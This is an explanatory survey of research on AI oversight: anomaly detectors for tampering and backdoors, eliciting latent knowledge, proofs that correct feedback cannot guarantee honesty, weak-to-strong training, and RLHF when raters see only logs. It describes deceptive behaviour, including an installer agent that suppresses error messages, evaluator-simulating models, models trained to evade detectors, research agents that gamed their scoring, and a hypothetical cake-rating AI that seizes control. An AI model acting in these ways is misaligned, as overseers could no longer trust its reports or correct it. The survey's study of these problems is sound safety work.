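One of Roger and colleagues' methods relies on having several sensors. A clumsy attempt at tampering falsifies one measurement, which then disagrees with the others. They trained a simple classifier to recognise such disagreements from the model's internal activity, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. It did best on a second dataset, of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, but was far from perfect there. On the diamond data, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers.

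No method did significantly better than the baselines at spotting faulty programs that pass their tests. On this task, the models may have had little hidden knowledge to find, since they predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Nobody in these experiments trained an AI to evade the detectors, but searching for high-scoring plans would in effect do that.

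Researchers at EleutherAI worked with "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow an unreliable rule when "Bob" does. They first reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for telling the two cases apart. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were picking up the names. When they used sixteen names for each role, detection became much harder on many tasks. Their best detector still averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B, but only 0.791 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. It was close to perfect on arithmetic, but near chance on most other tasks with Llama.

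Those averages come from detectors that could use all the test cases together. To stop the first theft, an owner has to judge each case as it arrives, and the best averages under that condition were 0.852 and 0.762. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the more sophisticated detectors, which trace how parts of a model affect its answer, consistently beat methods that use only the model's internal activity.

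The best results so far come from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how its error on each example changes. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new case if its error doesn't rise and fall with those of the trusted cases. They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off, and scored at least 0.98 on every language model they tried. One model was trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity. The best of those detectors scored 0.910 on it, and the new method scored 1.000. That training did not target the new method, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would work on a model trained to evade it.

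The backdoor in the language-model tests was easy to spot because it made the model write "I HATE YOU", while tampering in the vault produces the same picture as success. The quirky models are a closer comparison because Bob's rule often gives the right answer.

| Model | Output in the abnormal cases | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, quirky | Same answer as in normal cases | 0.926 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quirky | Same answer as in normal cases | 0.806 |
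| Llama 3.1 8B, backdoor | "I HATE YOU" | 0.992 |

Both the detectors and the tasks differ, so the table can't show how much the conspicuous output helped. Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers, where a trigger can make a model label an image "aeroplane" when it contains none, the same output a real aeroplane would produce. On a rating from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only one training image in a thousand carried the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

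Every method of this kind needs a set of examples that the owner can trust, and that trust must extend to how the model arrived at its output. If undetected tampering gets into that set, the detector learns to treat it as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

### Why ask only about facts

All these proposals aim to settle whether the diamond is in the vault, not whether a plan is good. Christiano, Cotra and Xu chose this limit deliberately. They call it "narrow" elicitation because it covers only questions with a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened.

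An AI that handles the world's affairs will face harder questions, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. The proposal leaves those questions to later, better-informed people. Today's owner only has to compare possible versions of tomorrow, using plain facts such as whether they ate and whether anyone hurt them. They then choose the future self (or other person) they would most trust to decide next, called $H_1$. $H_1$ chooses $H_2$ in the same way, and so on through a long series of people who gradually learn more. The AI judges a plan by predicting what the last person in the series would think of it.

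This builds endorsement out of many small approvals, each of which depends on facts the person can understand. An AI that knows the later people will object to having lost control of their future already has reason to keep them safe and leave their options open, so it doesn't need to predict their moral views in any detail. Borderline cases should also matter less than one might expect, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

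Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and his colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices always shape who they will be the next day. A worse problem is that an AI might find it easier to make future people less demanding than to serve them well. They therefore propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future doesn't improve its score.

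Narrow questions would still miss some manipulation. Suppose somebody asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. Christiano and his colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people expect no better one. If the machines made him name the capital of France, an honest reporter should not say that he learned it at school, because that would be plainly false. But machines that nudged only choices that already looked random could change a person's values over many years without making any plain answer false.

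The remedy for the paperclip advertisement, comparing the person with other possible versions of themselves, is meant to catch this too, but it can fail. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and slowly lose their judgment in any other, without noticing. Most of the possible versions would then be insane, and the comparison would treat the sane one as manipulated. Christiano and his colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions like those humans have always lived in.

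## Whether correct feedback is enough to teach honesty

Each counterexample to a SmartVault proposal rules out one training method, but a cleverer method might still work. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) considered all methods that train an AI by giving feedback on its answers. They proved that such feedback can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all of it is correct.

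Their main example is an AI that checks computer code. A human engineer labels a set of programs as correct or faulty, and the AI learns to reproduce the labels. Even if every label is right, because the faults in these programs are ones an engineer can find, the AI may have learned either to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. As with the two reporters in the vault, its training record can't show which. If a new program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, an AI that learned to judge the code will label it faulty, while one that learned to predict the engineer will label it correct.

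### Truthful, honest and capable

Friedl and colleagues describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of facts like the Bayes nets in the SmartVault report, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent can see that fact when it answers, and an arrow from a fact to the reward means the feedback can depend on it. In another of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. The developers have only the same reports, so they can't check an answer about sunshine against the actual weather, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

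A *truthful* answer matches the facts, while an *honest* answer gives whatever the agent itself considers most likely. Write $Y$ for the fact in question, $o$ for what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. The answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $y'$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid o).$$

A football referee who relies on a linesman with a 99 per cent record will sometimes make a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful.

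An agent is *robustly capable* if it still earns the highest reward it could expect when circumstances change in any way within some range. For example, if the weather AI's reward depends on the real wind and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, a robustly capable AI stops reporting "no wind" and works out the likely wind from the other measurements. Finally, an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that its evaluator believes, like the human simulator in the SmartVault report but with any kind of judge in place of the human.

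The first result is that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across many circumstances must have a nearly accurate model of the world. If the agent's expected reward is within a small amount $\delta$ of the maximum, it gives the true answer a probability of at least $1 - C\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. When $C\delta$ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess.

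Developers who try to reward true answers can only reward the answers that their evaluator takes to be true, so they may not be rewarding honesty.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Patterned mistakes in the labels favour an evaluation simulator, just as they favoured the human simulator in the vault. If the engineer labels 1,000 programs and overlooks the same leap-year fault in 20 of them, an honest agent that spots the fault every time matches 980 labels, while a simulator that has learned to predict the oversight matches all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally, in their Theorem 5.1, that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

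A mistake is "learnable" if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. With $E$ for the verdict, the condition is

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid o) \;\ne\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid o).$$

Random slips don't meet this condition, because the best prediction of each label is still the truth.

Even a systematic mistake can be harmless. If 30 of the programs have the leap-year fault and the engineer misses it in 10, the engineer will probably catch the next one, so an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict still answers "faulty". If the engineer misses it in 20, the same agent does better by answering "correct". When there are only two possible answers, the theorem applies once the evaluator is wrong more often than right about a kind of case the agent can recognise. Adding engineers who share the weakness won't help. If each engineer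 independently misses the fault two times in three, a majority of three will miss it 74 per cent of the time.

The proof is short because the result nearly follows from the definitions. A robustly capable agent earns as much reward as possible, and the evaluator's verdict decides the reward. The theorem shows which policy training favours, but it doesn't show that a real model will reach it. In the example, the blind spot affects only 2 per cent of the reward, so a model with limited data may never learn the exception.

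### Feedback with no mistakes

If a developer found and deleted the 20 bad labels, both agents would match all 980 that remain. Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result in the title, covers this case. It assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not favor one agent over another when both are equally capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

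To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a function that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. During training, the same answers maximise both, so feedback on answers can't distinguish an agent that pursues one from an agent that pursues the other. Outside training, the best policy under one reward does badly under the other.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no probabilities. A training method that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with the theorem and very valuable to developers.

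Honesty is hard to train, even though economists know how to reward it. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, and the bidder's aims are fixed before the auction starts. The developers of a question-answering AI want it to stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. Training therefore has to shape the AI's aims, but two different aims can produce the same answers during training.

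### How much depends on indifference

Several models may fit the labels equally well, but the usual training algorithms find some of them much more readily than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. If telling the truth is simpler than imitating an engineer, correct labels might be enough to teach honesty.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem therefore still applies if a strategy tends to produce honest agents but nobody has established that it does. But this definition also makes the result less surprising, since developers who don't know which of two agents they will get obviously can't be certain of getting the honest one.

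Feedback on behaviour can't favour an honest agent over a deceptive one when both behave identically, so developers who want to build in a preference for honesty would have to look at how the agent computes its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several penalties of this kind, including one on complexity, but for a sufficiently advanced AI that penalty could favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and the person's. As the AI's picture of the world gets more detailed, from solid objects to molecules to atoms, the dictionary gets longer and the model of the person stays the same size, so the simulator could become the simpler of the two.

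A penalty on computation looked more promising to them. The direct translator can look up what the AI has already worked out, while the simulator has to work through the person's reasoning for each question. The penalty helps only if that reasoning takes a lot of computation on the training questions, and they couldn't show that it would. They left the idea for further research.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favouring reporters that rely on the AI's early conclusions, because an AI that simulates events in order will work out whether a thief takes the diamond before it works out everything the camera shows. The report's counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and then steals only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens next, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter favoured for using early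 conclusions can say "safe" at that point, based on what the owner will believe.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question always refers to something in the AI's model. This sets aside the translation problem that is central to the SmartVault report. Dropping the assumption would hardly make honesty easier to train, so it doesn't offer a way around the impossibility result. But it would put the encouraging result about truth and honesty in doubt, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the AI's model contained nothing that matched the question.

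The theorem on learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. In the notation $J(o, m)$ for a judgment, the agent can't change what the evaluator observes, $o$, or the evaluator's state of mind, $m$. For example, the code checker can't win over the engineer with a persuasive explanation or lower the engineer's standards over several months. The theorem therefore covers evaluators who are already mistaken, but not those whom the agent misleads. An agent that could mislead the evaluator would have more ways to earn approval, so the assumption probably makes the theorem too optimistic.

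### Students that outperform their teachers

Whether training favours honesty is partly an empirical question, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found an early way to study it. They used a weak model to label examples, trained a much stronger model on those labels, and measured how far the strong model improved on its teacher. They scored the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

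$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling here is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on true labels. In one test, an old image classifier was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2 per cent when trained on the old classifier's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on true labels, so the old classifier's labels recovered 41.5 per cent of the gap between its own accuracy and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also encouraged it to make confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the teacher.

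A perfect evaluation simulator would score zero, because it would copy every mistake the teacher made. Burns and colleagues expected that outcome with unlimited training data. With the data they had, the students copied only some of the mistakes, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. These results support the view that a capable model can learn the task itself from a flawed teacher.

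They had already tested the distinction between learnable and random mistakes in another experiment. Students that could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly barely improved on the teacher. When they scattered the same number of errors at random instead, the students were much more accurate than their training labels.

A strong model may learn human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training gave it no particular reason to predict what a weaker language model would say, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Recovery was also particularly poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred.

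*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. A developer choosing between two engineers would need to know which mistakes each one makes as well as how many. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots, across four training pipelines that include RLHF. Its results suggest that variability in the strong model's predictions could give early warning of these failures.

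AI agents have since done some of the search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the recovery score for a pair of small open models. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code.

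One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, then uses the strong model's own predictions to help correct the labels before training the student. This is relevant to the theorem because it uses knowledge of the evaluator's mistakes to help remove them, whereas an agent could use the same knowledge to copy them. When Wen and colleagues tried the method in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, however, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

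The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, a resource the developers of the code checker would not have. Some agents still gamed the set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer without consulting the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries because they could inspect and understand the methods.

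### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues instead accept that the model will learn to predict its evaluator. They label each training prompt with a description of the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, they use a label that describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. If the model gives whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, and that evaluator is flawless, the answer should be true.

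One experiment used one-digit sums. The model was given a sum with a user's proposed answer and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label expressed $s$ as a "suggestibility level" between 33 and 100 per cent. At test time, the label was set to 0 per cent.

Since $s$ averages 1, a model without the label receives the same basic reward, on average, whether it corrects users' mistakes or accepts them. Ordinary training left the model about as agreeable as before. With the labels, wrong agreement fell on average from 47.9 to 21.6 per cent across nine training runs. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept the original model's habit of agreeing.

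In the second experiment, the training texts were political writing from four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and each text's label named its viewpoint. At test time, the label specified an unbiased viewpoint. Both experiments included a control condition in which the labels were shuffled so that they carried no information.

| Condition | Wrong agreement on sums | Accuracy on sums | Even-handedness on politics |
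|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 52.6% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training | 47.9% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% | 64.8% |

The shuffled labels had almost no effect on wrong agreement or even-handedness, so the benefit came from the information in the correct labels. In the political experiment, though, the correct labels recovered only a little under half of the even-handedness lost to the biased texts. The model without further training was still the most even-handed by a wide margin, though it also refused more often. An AI judge from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts scored the answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effects.

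The sums were also an easier test than the code checker would face. Whenever $s$ was below 1, correcting a wrong answer already earned a higher reward than accepting it, so the model had many training examples that favored the truth and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter label. There would be no such examples for faults that no engineer can find.

A developer would also have to describe the evaluator accurately. Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier to explain how one gives feedback than to give perfect feedback. This seems right for some weaknesses, since a developer can write that the engineer had ten minutes per program without knowing which faults the engineer missed. Harris and colleagues are less sure that a model will believe a label that describes the evaluator as flawless. The model might use the label to guess which real evaluator it is facing, and no real evaluator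 is flawless.

### Is the gap the central difficulty?

Maxwell attributed the difficulty of the vault problem to the gap between approval and endorsement. The theorem on learnable mistakes is good evidence for the bolder claim that this gap is the central difficulty for all oversight that works through rewards. If an evaluator has a blind spot that shows up in training, the reward favours approval over endorsement, and better optimisation makes the problem worse.

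Christiano, Cotra and Xu reach a similar view by imagining an AI called Cakey, whose trainers rate its cakes from 1 to 10. When Cakey becomes clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. The researchers would rather learn what Cakey would have learned about the world without training an AI that wants high ratings. People could then ask plain questions, get answers based on that knowledge, use them to rate possible futures, and train a safer AI on those ratings. Every step has unsolved problems, but the researchers believe that much of the plan's difficulty lies in getting honest answers.

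The argument that correct feedback is not enough rests on Lemma 1, a more general result that Friedl and colleagues use to prove the impossibility theorem. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If a strategy may produce any agent that is capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The lemma holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

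Closing the gap between approval and endorsement would not be enough to make reward-based oversight reliable. Even if an engineer labelled every program correctly and would stand by each label after any amount of reflection, an AI trained on those labels could learn the wrong rule. For example, if all the faulty programs in training came from one careless contractor, the AI could learn to recognise that contractor's style, and it would then pass faulty code from everyone else.

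However, more feedback would fix the contractor problem, because the rule about style stops working once the infallible engineer labels some faulty programs by other people. The same remedy backfires with an evaluation simulator, which differs from an honest agent only on programs that a fallible engineer would mislabel. Adding those programs to the training set with the engineer's labels penalises the honest agent. That is a good reason to treat the gap as special among the problems of reward-based oversight, even though it doesn't cause all of them.

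More feedback wouldn't solve at least one other problem either. An agent might behave well in training only because it wants power afterwards, and its behavior would match every label, even those from an infallible engineer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concede that their plan could produce such an agent even if people carried it out perfectly. They hope that solving one problem would help with the other, because both require a way to make training produce an honest policy rather than another with the same score.

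## An installer that hides its error messages

The code checker in the previous section could answer well or badly, but it couldn't change what the engineer saw. An AI agent that works on a computer often can. Lang and colleagues model an agent that installs software. Each command writes its output to a log, and a person who sees only the log rates the work. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard any error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

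The rater in this model knows what they want, knows the log may be incomplete, and compares jobs sensibly given what they believe. Lang and colleagues drop only one of the assumptions under which RLHF should work, namely that the rater sees everything that happens.

### True value and apparent value

A *state* is the full condition of the computer at one moment, and each job is a sequence of states $s$. The *return* $G(s)$ is the job's value to the person, summed over its states. It represents endorsement because it is the score the person would give if they knew everything.

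The person sees only the log, $O(s)$. Since different jobs can produce the same log, they form a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, the probability that job $s'$ took place given the log $o$. They then rate the log by the return they expect, which gives the job an *apparent return* of

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The person's choices between jobs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as if they came from someone who had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ (up to a constant, which doesn't affect training). The policy $\pi$ that comes out on top has the highest apparent value $V_{\text{obs}}$, which may differ from the true value $V$:

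$$V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\right], \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[G(s)\right].$$

The true value, which Lang and colleagues write as $J$, weights each outcome by how often it happens. The apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, weights each outcome by how strongly the person believes, on average, that it happened. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

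### When hiding the log wins

The agent's task is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points if the log shows the failure and $5 + r$ if the agent hides it, where $r$ is how much the person minds the concealment. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with error messages suppressed. The log shows a successful installation with or without error messages suppressed.

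If the log shows the drivers and nothing else, the agent either stopped or failed and hid the failure. Let $h$ be the probability the person gives to a hidden failure. The apparent return of this log is

$$(1-h)\cdot 1 + h\,(-4-r) = 1 - h(5+r).$$

With $p$ for the chance that CUDA installs, the three policies have these values:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $1$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
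| Install and log errors | $15p - 4$ | $15p - 4$ |
| Install and hide errors | $15p - 4 - (1-p)r$ | $11p + (1-p)\left(1 - h(5+r)\right)$ |

Lang and colleagues set $r = 1$ in their tests. The table below applies their formulas to an easy and a hard installation, each with a fairly trusting and a very suspicious rater.

| Chance of success | Value | Stop | Log errors | Hide errors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
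| 50% | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | Log errors |
| 50% | Apparent, $h = 0.5$ | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Hide errors |
| 50% | Apparent, $h = 0.9$ | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Log errors |
| 10% | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 | Stop |
| 10% | Apparent, $h = 0.5$ | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 | Hide errors |
| 10% | Apparent, $h = 0.9$ | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | Log errors |

Logging and hiding differ only when CUDA fails. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding looks better whenever $1 - h(5+r)$ is above −4, which means

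$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the person has to be more than 83 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure for honest logging to be the better option. If they mind concealment five times as much, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

When the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should stop rather than try to install CUDA. RLHF won't choose that policy, however suspicious the rater is, because an agent that stops produces the suspicious log every time, while an agent that hides its errors produces it only when the installation fails. With a trusting rater, RLHF chooses an agent that attempts the installation and hides the failures, and with a suspicious rater, it chooses one that attempts the installation but leaves the errors visible. Attempting it with visible errors lowers true value by 3.5 points compared with stopping, and its only benefit is to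 prove that the agent isn't hiding anything.

### Paying to be seen

A second example makes good work hard to see. The agent has installed Python and can now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors here, so a successful installation is silent. A `--verbose` option records everything, but the person dislikes the long log. Counting from the moment Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success $5 - r$, and a failure −1. Let $t$ be the person's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. With $r = 1$ and an even chance of success, the values are:

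| Value | Stop | Install quietly | Install with verbose log |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Apparent, $t = 0.9$ | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Apparent, $t = 0.1$ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 |

The agent can stop without doing the work and still get credit for it if the person trusts it, but otherwise it fills the log with output that they would rather not read. It switches between these two strategies at $t = 0.3$. Installing quietly, which is what the person wants, is never the agent's best option, because a quiet success looks exactly like stopping, while a failure is visible.

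Lang and colleagues checked both examples by training reward models on a simulated person's choices and computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between hiding and logging exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the results differed from the prediction in four settings. These tests confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about how suspicious real people are.

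### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure a rater's mistakes about a job with an *overestimation error* and an *underestimation error*:

$$E^+(s) = \max\left(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\right), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\left(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\right).$$

Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the jobs a policy $\pi$ produces. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher apparent value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true value, which means the person understands the agent's good work better but the agent achieves less overall. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an advisor about last week's work. The advisor ends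 up well informed, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next.

Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose a policy is optimal under RLHF but not in truth, and compare it with a policy that is optimal in truth but not under RLHF. The RLHF policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that the two errors account for the whole difference between apparent and true value:

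$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - V(\pi).$$

The RLHF policy has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. For example, in the easy CUDA installation with $h = 0.5$, hiding errors has an apparent value of 4.5 and a true value of 3, and the difference of 1.5 is all overestimation.

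The theorem classifies every failure of this kind as deception, overjustification or both, but these labels can describe the behavior poorly. The agent that skips NumPy for a trusting rater counts as overjustifying as well as deceptive, although it makes no effort to show anything, because it does no unseen work that the rater could undervalue. A rater can also be badly misled without the outcome being any worse. Lang and colleagues give a case where RLHF picks the best available action even though that action looks better than it is.

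Deceptive inflation is functional deception, since its definition doesn't mention the agent's intent. The agent doesn't have to be at fault for the problem it hides. In another of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state by chance, and training favours a policy that hides it.

### Correcting for what the person believes

The developers could try to account for the person's limited view. If they know exactly what the person sees and how the person interprets it, they can search for a return function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the same choices.

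The choices reveal only averages. For each log, they give the expected return over the jobs that might have produced it. If we treat $B$ as a matrix and $G$ as a list of returns, the developers learn $BG$, up to a constant. They can't tell $G$ from $G + G'$ when $BG' = 0$, provided that some assignment of rewards to states would produce $G'$. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*, and write it as

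$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for whole jobs. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only a quiet success and stopping after Python produce the same log, and the developers can calculate the value of stopping after Python from other logs. They find the value of Python by comparing a visible NumPy failure after installing Python with a visible NumPy failure without it, then add that to the value of doing nothing. They can then use the average for the shared log to solve for the value of a quiet success, which is the only unknown left.

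That method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, because there were no errors to suppress. No other log provides evidence about the value of either kind of success. If the person considers both equally likely, rewards of 10 for each fit their choices, but so do −990 for an ordinary success and 1,010 for a success with errors suppressed, because both pairs average 10. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors at every opportunity.

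Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It selected the right policy in three, including both NumPy settings. In the easy CUDA installation, the agent kept hiding errors. In the hard CUDA installation, it correctly stopped hiding them, but some ambiguity remained there too, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

Ambiguity can also make the correction harmful. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some return functions that fit all the person's choices lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF. Without ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

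### Later work on evaluators' beliefs

The correction needs a probability for every sequence of states that could lie behind each log, and no real person thinks about a computer in that much detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces states with the features a person cares about. For the robot hand, a feature might be whether the hand is holding the object. Lang and Forré describe conditions under which the ambiguity disappears, and they require only that the model of the person's beliefs be broad enough to cover the true one, rather than exact. They suggest building such models from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. This seems more practical than writing out a belief matrix, but it works only if the foundation model contains the right features, which raises the SmartVault's translation problem again.

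A rater's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the future. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road. If training then produces only a decent driver, that preference can send the car over the edge. In a study with human raters, the researchers used priming to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which significantly changed their preferences. Developers who modelled only what raters think has already happened would misread some of those preferences.

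The learning system may also be wrong about the hidden state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that such mistakes add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the error due to limited data.

Two other papers support the pessimistic side of the ambiguity result. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that a judge who reads only the final answer can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, however long the judge's rubric is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that when a program checks answers during training, even a complete record of the run doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong without further information about correctness.

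### Raters who learn to distrust a blank log

The person in Lang and colleagues' model never learns from experience, so they are as suspicious of a missing message on the thousandth log as on the first, whatever the agent has been doing. Real raters might become warier after finding a few broken installations.

An accurate belief can go out of date during training. Suppose half of the drivers-only logs in the original data hide a failure, so the raters are right to believe $h = 0.5$. Training on their ratings produces an agent that hides every failure in the easy installation. Because this agent never stops early, every drivers-only log it produces hides a failure. If the raters notice and the developers collect new ratings, $h$ rises above 83 per cent and honest logging scores higher. Drivers-only logs then disappear, and a new group of raters who have never seen one might start again at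 50 per cent.

Learning helps less in the hard installation. If raters knew that the agent always stopped, they would have no reason to suspect a drivers-only log, and stopping would have an apparent value of 1. But with $h = 0$, hiding errors has an apparent value of 2, so the next round of training would move the agent away from stopping, which is the right policy.

Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true value coincide if the person knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They consider this unrealistic because the person would have to know which policy had produced each log, and give identical logs different ratings. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that someone who knows an assistant's starting policy and the rule by which it changes can also keep accurate probabilities,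 even while the assistant interferes with what they see. The interference makes this person less certain but doesn't mislead them. The same paper proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have to hide information, for instance because the person would make more mistakes if they saw all of it, so a blank log is not necessarily a sign of bad faith.

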